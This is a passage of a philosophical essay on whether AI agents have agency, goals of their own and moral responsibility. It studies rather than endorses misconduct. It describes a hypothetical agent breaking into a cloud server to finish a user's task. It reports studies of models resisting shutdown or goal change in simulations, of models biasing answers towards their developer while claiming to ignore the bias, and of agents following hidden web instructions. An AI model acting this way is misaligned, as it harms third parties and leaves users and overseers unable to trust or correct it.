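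A thermostat on its own fails the test. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The same applies to most software trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards, because the finished program generally doesn't adapt as the training process does. Much of a simple system's goal-directedness therefore comes from whoever or whatever made it, which supports Johnson's view that an account of what the system does should include its designer.

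A language model's weights, the numbers that training sets, also normally stay fixed once it is in use. This doesn't necessarily stop an AI system from counting as an agent, because it can respond to error messages and descriptions of its tools as it works. If a user tells it that the delete command now only moves files to an archive, it will probably use that command more freely. Whether this counts as adapting its policy depends on how we divide the system into variables, and Kenton and colleagues accept that their method's results depend on this choice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a sharper version of the criticism. It describes a causal model in which Kenton and colleagues' algorithm finds an agent only when someone draws the mechanisms as separate variables, although the model is essentially the same either way. The paper replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a continuous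 measure of how goal-directed a system is.

### Matchboxes and bacteria

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a definition of agency that doesn't require a mind, only three conditions. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its environment can act on each other. It must be autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without an outside trigger. And it must be adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes.

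Whether something meets these conditions depends on how closely one looks at it, which they call the level of abstraction. One of their examples is MENACE, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that the British researcher Donald Michie made from about 300 matchboxes full of coloured beads. After each game, the operator adds or removes beads so that winning moves become more likely. Someone who watches only the games sees a player that improves, while someone who can also see the matchboxes sees a fixed procedure for moving beads that doesn't change its own rules.

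AI agents have the same ambiguity. MJ Rathbun could edit the file that described its personality, and so change its later behavior. This makes the agent adaptable if the file is part of it, but not if the agent is only the model, which the edits don't change. Floridi and Sanders would say that both descriptions can be correct at their own levels. This is less helpful to a court, which has to choose a level, and each party will prefer the one that helps its case.

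Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set a higher standard in 2009. They belong to the enactivist tradition, which explains minds by starting from living things, and they also have three conditions:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings through its own activity. A bacterium builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water, whereas an observer decides where a thermostat ends.
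- Asymmetry: the system is the main source of its interaction with its surroundings. A leaf in a stream interacts with the water too, but a fish regulates how it does so.
- Norms: the system can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own organisation. A bacterium that swims away from sugar does badly by the bacterium's own standard, because it needs the sugar to survive.

An AI agent does fairly well on asymmetry, since it decides which pages to open and which programs to run, but it does badly on the other two criteria. The developer decides what counts as part of the agent. Failing to book the class is a failure by Alice's standard, because the agent doesn't need the class, or anything else, to keep itself going. An agent that had to earn money to pay for its own servers would be a more interesting case, although it would have to depend on the money to keep itself going, and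 not just have the server costs charged to its account.

This definition fits living things well, but I'd hesitate to use it to decide whether Alice's agent pursued a goal. The agent found a way around the outage whether or not it had anything at stake. The condition about norms is better suited to deciding whether a final goal is the system's own.

### Learning what actions lead to

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin connects agency to how a system learned. Both supervised learning and reinforcement learning teach a system to produce particular outputs in response to inputs. In supervised learning, the system learns from examples with correct answers, such as pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", and its answer about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, an output can change what the system meets later,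 so the system has to learn that some actions are worth taking because of what they make possible. For Butlin, this sensitivity to instrumental value makes reinforcement learning systems agents, while supervised learning systems are not.

Developers usually train language models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve them at various tasks. On Butlin's view, the models' agency would seem to come mainly from the reinforcement learning, especially on tasks with many steps. This gives developers another reason to keep records of that training, because those records are the most likely to explain why an agent prefers one course of action to another.

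*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) gives a broader account with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Only goal-directedness is necessary for being an agent at all. A system is minimally goal-directed if it aims for certain states in many different situations and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. Dung understands "aims for" in Dennett's way. A chess program can qualify because it is useful to say that it wants the queen. A pocket calculator doesn't, because saying that it wants correct answers predicts nothing extra.

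Two of his examples show why the other dimensions aren't enough, and how something can be high on one dimension and low on another. A robot that chose all its movements at random might act without anyone's help and affect the world, but its behaviour would have no purpose. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, has many goals and plans but very little efficacy, which is the ability to affect the world without someone else's help.

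Dung also separates two ways of pursuing a goal. In habitual control, a system has learned which action usually works in each situation. In goal-directed control, it represents possible outcomes and their value, and chooses an action by working out what each option would lead to. Psychologists tell the two apart in animals with outcome devaluation experiments. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unpleasant to the rat while it is away from the lever. If the rat stops pressing as soon as it returns, it was pressing to get the food, and if it carries on, it was acting from habit. This test is similar to Kenton and colleagues', and researchers would need few resources to run it on AI agents.

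According to Dung, a chatbot without tools scores low on efficacy and autonomy, because it only writes text, and only when someone prompts it. A language model that can use a browser and runs on a schedule has a good deal of both. Engineers can therefore make a system much more of an agent without changing the model. If agency depends partly on tools and permissions, the deployer who grants them helps determine how much of an agent the system is.

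### Seven dimensions

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, use seven dimensions. Each is a capacity that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

1. Representation: detecting and representing the environment, the system's own state and the things it could do.
2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals, or ways of valuing outcomes, and using internal resources to pursue them.
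3. Expectation: combining the first two to estimate how valuable each available action would be.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting an action on the basis of those estimates or other criteria.
5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out a sequence of actions over time.
6. Learning: noticing when things turn out differently from what it expected, and revising its expectations.
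7. Autonomy: using the other six capacities without outside control or intervention.

Chai and Railton don't add these up into a score. A motion-sensitive light switch does little more than start a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a suitable place on a reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner can learn a map of the room and turn itself on when there is dust. Chai and Railton are willing to call both the larva and the vacuum agents, as long as we remember how limited they are. A grain of sand is not an agent, even if the current carries it along the same path as the larva.

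The larva and the vacuum also show why they prefer profiles to a single threshold. The vacuum is better at learning maps and the larva is better at looking after itself, so asking which is more of an agent seems pointless. A yes-or-no answer would also put the vacuum in the same class as a human and leave out the differences that explain which problems each can solve. Dung would similarly say that one system has more agency overall than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

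Profiles are more useful than a threshold for deciding what precautions to take. An agent that plans well but is poor at noticing unexpected results should not do anything irreversible, while one that learns a lot after release needs retesting later. A law can still set a threshold on a single dimension, so that a court can decide whether a statute applies without having to weigh seven numbers. The EU's product liability directive does something like this by requiring courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning.

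Chai and Railton say that most AI systems still get their goals from people, while the systems form sub-goals and plans. They don't think agency requires goals to come from outside, since humans and other animals also change their end goals. On their account, an AI system can be an agent in the minimal sense while working entirely on somebody else's objective.

### Agency without intelligence

Chai and Railton think agency and intelligence developed together, because acting on the world is a way of learning about it. Floridi disagrees about AI. His *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) argues that language models work statistically on the form of texts, not their meaning. In 2025 he extended this argument, claiming that agency can take several quite different forms and that AI is a new one. The abstract of his lecture *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* (Moritz College of Law)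 describes systems that act effectively and solve problems without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. He would rather ask what kind of agents these systems are than whether they really think.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "intelligence". Chai and Railton use it for flexible problem-solving, which an agent shows to some degree when it gets around a maintenance outage. Floridi means something closer to understanding. But part of the disagreement may be empirical. If a system works only on the form of texts, one might expect it to do badly when its actions have effects unlike anything in its training data, and researchers can test that. Even if the system did well, Floridi could still say that success isn't understanding, so the result would count against his explanation more than his definition.

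His view is useful for thinking about responsibility because it lets us say that Alice's agent really did pursue her goal by breaking into a server, without suggesting that it knew what it was doing in the way a burglar does.

Some philosophers object to crediting AI systems with even minimal agency. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems can act, without asking whether or how this is possible. *AI and the relationship between agency, autonomy, and moral patiency* argues that current systems are not agents, partly on the ground that they operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. That description fits a thermostat, but it poorly describes an AI agent that gets its objective from a user's request and takes steps nobody wrote in advance. The paper's other grounds, such as a lack of critical self-reflection, concern more demanding kinds of agency.

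Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), reject attempts to measure agency. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to each other, and to machines, in particular social settings, rather than a property inside an individual. They point to a study in which some people treated a chatbot as an agent and others didn't. They also suspect that companies benefit from talk of "increasingly agentic" models because it shifts blame from the company to the software.

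They are right about the incentive, but an agent's choices need not release whoever is in charge of it from responsibility, as with dogs and small children. The argument against measurement is weaker. Whether the mouse changes direction when the experimenters move the cheese doesn't depend on whether people agree to call it an agent. Social conventions could affect the results of the two formal tests, though, because observers have to choose the starting weights in one and the variables in the other.

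### Four systems compared

The table applies the criteria to a boulder, a thermostat, a chess program that searches ahead using fixed rules, and a current AI agent built on a language model. Many of the verdicts are judgement calls, and the people who proposed the criteria might dispute some of them.

| Criterion | Boulder | Thermostat | Chess program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intentional stance predicts it well | No | Barely | Yes | Yes |
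| A goal explains its behaviour better than a fixed rule does | No | About equal | Yes | Usually |
| It would adapt if its actions had different effects | No | No, without its designers | Only if someone updates the rules it searches with | Often, if it finds out |
| Interactive, autonomous and adaptable | No | Interactive only | Not adaptable | Yes, if its memory counts as part of it |
| Individuality, asymmetry and its own norms | No | No | No | Asymmetry at most |
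| It learned the instrumental value of its actions | No | No | No, though a program like AlphaZero did | Yes, to the extent that reinforcement learning shaped it |
| Aims for some state in many situations | No | Borderline | Yes | Yes |
| Profile on the seven dimensions | Nothing | Detects one thing and responds | Strong on expectation and planning, weak on learning | Fairly strong on most, but people set its goals |

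None of the criteria counts the boulder as an agent. They give different results for the thermostat, mainly because some are based on what a system does and others on what it would do if things changed. They also differ on the chess program, because it pursues a goal very well in one small world but can't cope if that world changes. A hand-written program and one that taught itself might play identical moves, but only the second would be an agent by Butlin's criterion. This counts against his criterion if we are interested in what a system does now, but less so if we want to know how it came to do it.

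The AI agent counts as an agent under most of the criteria, at least with some qualifications. The exception is the definition based on living things, which requires an agent to have something of its own to gain or lose. Alice's agent could work all night to get her into the class, and break into a server in the process, without meeting that condition.

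## When are an agent's goals its own?

An independent agent would need final goals of its own. People who discuss "autonomous" AI often confuse having such goals with being able to work unsupervised. An agent can work all night towards somebody else's goal, as Alice's agent did.

### Doing a job and choosing one

*Much Ado About Autonomy*, a Substack essay about AI agents, distinguishes "loose" autonomy, which is independence in carrying out a task, from "strict" autonomy, which is originating one's own objectives. Remote Agent, a program that took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, had plenty of loose autonomy. Signals take too long to reach a distant probe for engineers to steer it in real time, so they gave the program high-level goals and it worked out the commands. When an electronics unit appeared to fail, the program rebooted it without human input. It had no strict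 autonomy, because people at NASA still decided what the mission was for.

A prisoner, by contrast, can do very little without permission but still has ambitions of his own. So we can infer little about whose goals an agent serves from how many hours it works without supervision.

### Five tests

There are at least five ways to test whether a final goal is a system's own, and each gets some cases wrong.

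On the origin test, a goal is a system's own if it didn't come from someone else. This explains why Remote Agent's mission wasn't its own, but it also implies that hardly any human has goals of her own. A violinist's parents might give her an instrument when she is four, make her practise and praise her when she does. If she turns down a better-paid job at thirty to keep playing, that goal is hers, even though her parents planned for her to want it. The test also gives the wrong answer for a program that picks its objective by counting the clicks of a Geiger counter. No person chose the objective, but that doesn't make it the program's own in any interesting sense. The violinist's goal seems to be hers because of how it fits into her life now, which the other tests try to capture.

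Under the persistence test, a goal is the system's own if it survives a change of instructions. This excludes goals that disappear with the prompt, but includes some that a person plainly assigned. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had AI models manage a simulated share portfolio. For the first 15 steps, each model's standing instructions were to maximise profit. The researchers then changed the goal in those instructions to minimising emissions and ran 10 more steps. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. By the persistence test, maximising profit would be these two models' own goal, although the researchers had assigned it. The models may not have detected the change, because the researchers edited the original instructions instead of sending a new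 message.

Under the defiance test, a goal counts as the system's own if the system acts on it against its deployer's wishes. An employee who leaks documents because her conscience troubles her is not just pursuing her employer's goals. But suppose an agent reads a stranger's hidden instructions on a web page and follows them by sending the stranger its deployer's files. The agent has defied its deployer, but the goal it served was the stranger's. The test also misses goals that people share with their employers. A nurse who would care for her patients even if the hospital stopped paying her may never have a reason to disobey it.

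On the revision test, a goal is the system's own if the system can change it in response to reasons. The violinist could give up music if she came to think it was ruining her marriage. Chai and Railton explain that such flexibility is useful because a creature that relies on fixed responses can't adapt much when conditions change, although fixed responses take less thought and work well in familiar conditions. But some of our most personal goals don't respond to reasons at all. A father may want his son to be well whatever anyone tells him, and this goal is as much his own as any. And someone who adopts whatever goal the last clever speaker recommended is very open to reasons but seems to have few goals of her own.

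The endorsement test comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt's paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. He imagined two drug addicts who both want the drug. One hates his craving and wants to resist it, so the force that moves him to take the drug is one he doesn't regard as his own. The other is happy to have the craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Frankfurt called a creature that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on a "wanton", and he thought that animals and very young children were wantons. An AI agent that pursued a goal without any attitude towards pursuing it would also be a wanton.

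Alfred Mele, another American philosopher, described a case that causes trouble for this test. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she values philosophy above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth has other interests. Their dean wants more publications, so he has brainwashers instill Ann's values in Beth overnight. When Beth reflects the next morning, she endorses her new priorities wholeheartedly, but they don't seem to be her own. Frankfurt accepted the uncomfortable conclusion that if manipulators gave someone a whole new character, she would be responsible for what that character led her to do.

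### Goals that somebody planned

Developers, like Beth's dean, try to give a system particular values. Mele's zygote argument is about a much more careful designer. In a universe where earlier events fix everything that happens, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to occur in thirty years. She works out which arrangement of atoms in a zygote would lead to it, and puts that zygote in a woman called Mary. The child, Ernie, grows into a thoughtful man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he deliberates, decides what would be best, and does exactly what Diana planned. The argument then runs as follows:

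1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie isn't morally responsible for what he does.
2. In a universe like this, there is no relevant difference between Ernie and someone who grew from an ordinary zygote.
3. So nobody in such a universe is morally responsible for anything.

Mele presents the argument without committing himself to its conclusion. Derk Pereboom, who does accept a conclusion of this kind, approaches it through four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons, after reasoning about it and without any inner conflict:

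- In the first case, neuroscientists use a radio-like device to make his reasoning selfish just before he decides.
- In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life so that he would often reason selfishly.
- In the third, his family and community trained him to reason this way.
- In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a universe where earlier events fix everything.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not to blame in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to change the verdict. Michael McKenna replies that if the ordinary Plum seems responsible, and the differences between the cases don't matter, then the manipulated Plum may be responsible too. Both arguments rely on the similarity between the cases, which doesn't settle which verdict we should start from.

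Neither argument supports the common view that a designer who planned an agent's goals is responsible instead of the agent. If Pereboom is right, nobody in a universe like Plum's deserves blame, including the neuroscientists. On his view, the designer's plan isn't what excuses Plum, because Plum would be equally blameless if a machine that nobody had designed affected his brain in the same way.

It is easier to show that planning adds to the designer's responsibility. Diana meant the event to happen and knew that it would, so she would have to answer for it whether or not Ernie did. The example of the contract killer and his client shows that there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide between them. If we think ordinary adults are responsible despite their genes and upbringing, the natural conclusion is that Diana's plan adds to her responsibility without removing Ernie's. The argument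 that a manipulator both takes on responsibility and removes the agent's is strongest when the manipulator directly controls the agent at the moment of decision, as in Pereboom's first case, because Plum's reasoning then seems less his own.

Courtenage's claim that machines aren't responsible because designers fixed their beliefs and desires therefore needs more support. A better explanation may be that the machines can't understand moral reasons. Ernie is an adult with excellent judgement who understands what he is doing, so he would be responsible unless Diana's plan removed that responsibility. An AI agent that can't understand moral reasons isn't responsible, however it got its goals. Developers also know far less than Diana, and can end up training a different goal from the one they intended.

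### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and tries to reach a coin. The researchers trained a neural network to play it, rewarding the network only for getting the coin, which was always at the far right. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

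The reward was correct and the agent was competent, but it had learned to go right. Going right always led to the coin in training, and was probably easier to learn than finding the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. To distinguish it from incompetence, their formal definition requires that the new behaviour fit some goal better than it fits a fixed rule, a test that uses Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices.

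Another of their experiments is more relevant to the difference between sub-goals and final goals. An agent moved through a maze collecting keys, which it needed to open chests, and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was always worth picking up another key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. It seemed to have started pursuing keys as an end rather than a means. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model agent did something a little similar. It reliably fetched a key when it needed to unlock a door, but a key also influenced its behaviour when there was no door.

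The CoinRun problem was fairly easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues got much better results when they placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin in the altered levels without any reward information there. But each fix helps with a difference that somebody has thought to test, and it is much harder to list all the ways an agent's work for the public might differ from its training.

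Running right meets the first three tests fairly well. Nobody assigned the goal, it persisted when the coin moved, and it went against what the researchers wanted. Yet it would be strange to call this program an independent agent, because it can't consider whether running right is worthwhile and has no attitude towards doing so. The example shows that an unintended goal can be just a training error. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected humans for having descendants but left most of them caring more about food or love. People can reflect on those goals and decide which to keep, which may be why it seems natural to call the goals their own.

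### What language models prefer

A CoinRun agent plays one game, while a language model can compare almost any two outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether its choices fit together. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then looked for a set of scores that would predict the choices. In their model, each outcome has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

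P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the difference into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 2 and 1 and both spreads are 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 92% of the time.

The scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. The scores also implied some ugly trade-offs, such as GPT-4o trading roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

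Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Later work partly supports this conclusion but suggests it is too strong.

One problem is that the models had to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) asked models to rate the same countries on a scale instead. A hierarchy of countries appeared when the scale had four points and no neutral option, but the ratings became more uniform when a neutral fifth point was added. At least some of the hierarchy may therefore come from the response options.

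A second problem is that a model may not have a single set of preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, on four kinds of comparison. If a model with a single ranking plus random noise picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. A mixture of several consistent rankings often fitted the choices better than a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues suggest thinking of a model as a parliament of perspectives, though they claim only that it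 behaves *as if* it had several.

These rankings may not be rival values. OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of almost five rankings to explain which US cities it thought had more people, and that is a question of fact, not values. The models were also fairly small, so the result doesn't contradict the low rate of cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' largest models.

A third problem is that choosing an outcome on a questionnaire differs from working for it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences, since scores fitted to earlier choices predicted 94.4% of new ones. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other models judged the work in pairs without knowing what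 the sponsor had promised.

| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first version |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to do good work, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" (or translator, and so on) | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% |

The models did no better when promised that success would bring about something they had apparently wanted. Their work got worse when the promise was money for a harmful cause, so they didn't ignore promises completely, as they might have if they hadn't believed them. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the values that affected the work were most likely ones developers had instilled on purpose.

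Models show preferences when they choose which tasks to do. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then start the one they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This tendency was stronger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Almost all of them liked "leisure" questions best. The researchers made these by letting models write whatever they wanted and then working out which questions would produce similar answers.

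Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't easily explain many of these preferences, since developers often reward models for tedious work. This is some evidence of goals that nobody intended. The result about leisure is weaker than it seems. A model might choose those questions only because their answers resemble the text it already tends to produce.

The best evidence that models' values affect the work they do for users comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). In one test, a user asked for the most accurate estimate possible of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that, because of a bet, money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates leaned towards the good cause. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude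 Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its figure several times, ending at 36 million. Its summarised reasoning repeatedly included claims that it was ignoring the bet.

In a more realistic test, Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the company was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias towards their own developer. Many of the biases were small, and Betley and colleagues don't claim that the models pursue these values everywhere. Still, giving biased answers is a form of defiance, since the users wanted unbiased ones.

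The giraffe case is also a reason to doubt that we can apply Frankfurt's test by asking a model what it endorses. The model gave a wrong account of what it was doing even while doing it. A model's statement that it has reflected on a goal and stands by it is therefore weak evidence that it has done so.

### Do AI agents already have goals of their own?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), who supervised Wang and colleagues' experiments, say in *How to Count AIs* that AI agents have goals of their own. In their account, an agent's goals come from its original training data, two kinds of later reward training, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the environment. These influences are vague and often conflict, so no person fully knows or shares the resulting goals. They compare training to scolding a puppy for urinating indoors, which may teach it only to avoid the living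 room. They claim only that treating AI systems as agents with goals is the best way to predict and influence what they do, not that the systems are conscious.

Their argument relies mainly on the origin and defiance tests, since they emphasise the gap between what people want and what agents do. CoinRun shows why such a gap isn't enough. They also say that Anthropic is trying to give Claude goals of its own when it trains Claude to be honest even if a user or an employee demands otherwise. That seems reasonable, as it did with the violinist, but a goal a developer deliberately instilled would fail the origin test. It could be Claude's own only because it persists and can override orders.

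Arbel and colleagues also point to simulations in which models tried to avoid shutdown or changes to their goals, sometimes by harmful means. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less favourable to having their preferences changed, though they didn't find that the models actively resisted. Resistance is worrying, but it doesn't show whose goal the system is protecting. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so a robot might resist being switched off only to finish an errand somebody gave it.

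The British computer scientist Murray Shanahan, with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, offers a different explanation of such behaviour in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They argue that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. If it says that it wants to survive, it may be continuing the sort of story in which machines say this. They give the example of a game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of something" has usually picked an object, but a chatbot may not have. If a user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies.

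This reply relies on persistence and endorsement. If the character changes with the context, its goals don't last, and there may be nobody behind the character to endorse them. Menon and colleagues' other experiments fit this quite well. Most recent models kept to an assigned goal for 30 steps under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker model that had drifted from the goal, many drifted too, as if continuing its role. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drifting across the tests. But Wang and colleagues found similar preferences in all 20 models, which suggests that some tendencies remain when the role changes. Shanahan and his co-authors also accept that playing a role can do real harm if the system can act. For example, an agent playing a role could empty someone's bank account.

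Others say that agents don't have their own goals. Chai and Railton hold this view of current systems because people still specify most of their goals. *Much Ado About Autonomy* goes further and claims that only a human can define the goal of an agent's task. Both rely on the origin test, although Chai and Railton's point that animals can change their ends is closer to the revision test. Their description fits most everyday tasks, but it doesn't account for the models' standing preferences, which affected how they estimated giraffe spots even though the user had asked for accuracy.

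On the evidence so far, language models have some preferences that no user gave them, and these can influence how they carry out tasks. There is much less evidence that they pursue final goals from one task to the next, and very little that they revise those goals for good reasons or endorse them on reflection. I think this falls short of independent agency, though someone who cares mainly about predicting what agents will do could reasonably set a lower standard.

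If agents like Alice's have a goal of their own, it is most plausibly to finish the task. Arbel and colleagues say that developers reward models for persisting through difficulties until they succeed, and that models trained this way seem inclined to pursue goals as well as able to. If so, Alice gave her agent the goal of getting her a place in the class, and the developer supplied much of its determination to do so. Investigators could test this by rerunning the night's events and adding a message from Alice, just before the break-in, that she no longer wants the class. If the agent stopped, it was probably still serving her goal. If it understood the message and broke in anyway, it would be pursuing a goal she had given up, and the developer would have to explain what made it continue.

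## When could an AI agent answer for its own actions?

Suppose Alice's agent breaks into the server even after reading that she no longer wants the class, and investigators find that it pursues the same goal in later tasks and that the goal passes whichever of the five tests of ownership they prefer. The agent would then be independent, but it might not be to blame. A wolf that kills a sheep is pursuing a goal of its own, and so is a toddler who bites another child to get a toy back. People fence out the wolf and pull the toddler away, but they don't blame either as they would an adult.

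A moral agent can understand moral reasons and act on them, which is different from having goals of its own. An AI agent that worked only on other people's objectives, but refused harmful ones because they would hurt somebody, would be closer to a moral agent than a wolf pursuing its own goals.

### Responding to moral reasons

In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) connect responsibility with what they call guidance control. People have guidance control when an action comes from their own decision-making process and that process responds to reasons. It doesn't require the ability to do otherwise, so people could have it even if earlier events fix everything that happens.

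To respond to reasons, people must recognise them in a pattern that others can follow, and some of those reasons must be moral. They must also be able to act on the reasons they recognise, though Fischer and Ravizza set a low standard for this ability. Someone who knows that an act is wrong and does it anyway is usually to blame, so a theory that excused everyone who ignored a good reason would excuse most wrongdoers. The process that leads to the act must also be the person's own, which for Fischer and Ravizza includes seeing oneself as a fair target for other people's praise and blame.

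Alice's agent wrote that the break-in was high-impact and then did it. A human who did that would have no excuse. But the agent's stated reason to stop was Alice's rule about asking first. It didn't mention the moral reason, which was the harm to the cloud provider or its customers.

Psychologists have a way to separate the two in children. Elliot Turiel and others found that children as young as three or four treat rules about harm differently from mere conventions. They accept that talking during story time is fine if the teacher allows it, but many say hitting someone would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. Researchers could give an agent a similar test by telling it that no rule forbids the break-in and that Alice doesn't mind, and then varying how badly strangers would suffer. They should watch what the agent does, since a model trained on a lot of moral philosophy can write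 the right answer. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) accepts that AI systems may be able to represent complex moral judgements, but a system could represent a judgement without acting on it. The Hugging Face attacker that carried on once another agent posted a go-ahead seems to have treated the harm as a question of permission.

### Giving an account of oneself

A moral agent can also discuss what it did with the people it affected. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls agents "conversable" if others can challenge them with reasons and get reasons back. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that digital systems can never rationally count as moral agents, because they are too impermanent, and too entangled with large companies, for anyone to persuade or dissuade them. "Never" seems too strong, because companies could build systems that last longer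 and are less dependent on the companies themselves. But the paper's description fits many current agents. If Z asked Alice's assistant the next morning why it had broken in, the model might just read the log and write an explanation, as a stranger with the same log could.

The explanation might also be false, like the model's claims to be ignoring the bet about the giraffes. People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (Waltermann, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants compared a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other was well educated. Participants rated the man as better qualified whether he was the streetwise candidate or the educated one, and apparently believed they were judging by the qualifications. Waltermann uses such results to argue that humans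 are less clearly "real" agents than they think, so the law can't exclude AI just by saying that it isn't a real agent.

Her evidence makes it unreasonable to demand perfect self-knowledge from a machine. But a person still differs from a log reader, because a person who accepts a criticism can remember it and behave differently next month. An agent's explanation would be worth more if the same agent then changed its behavior, including in tasks nobody had mentioned.

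### The argument from companies

The philosopher Christian List thinks AI systems could meet the conditions for responsibility because some companies already do. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he uses Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts didn't hold anyone responsible to an extent that seemed adequate. List thinks treating the company itself as responsible could have closed that gap in responsibility.

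He doesn't argue that something must be responsible whenever there is a gap to fill. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which no human is to blame, and that doesn't make the hurricane responsible. He proposes three conditions, which he takes to be jointly sufficient, at least after some fine-tuning:

1. Moral agency: it can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
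2. Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make those judgements, or reasonable access to it.
3. Control: it has the control it needs to choose between its options.

Animals pursue goals but fail the first condition. List thinks well-organised companies can meet all three, because their ethics committees and compliance departments judge what the company may do and can change what it does. If committees and procedures can form a moral agent, he sees no reason in principle why electronics couldn't. He says early AI systems don't come close. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) extends the comparison to free will, which it analyses as intentional agency, a choice between alternatives, and control over the resulting actions.

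An obvious objection is that a company can respond to moral reasons only because the people in it can. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions are moral agents, but only in a weak sense that reduces to the moral agency of their human members. List answers that it matters only that a company responds to reasons, not how, and that an AI system might do so in another way. This is a good defence of the possibility of such a system, but companies are no evidence that anybody can build one, because every known company that responds to reasons has people in it.

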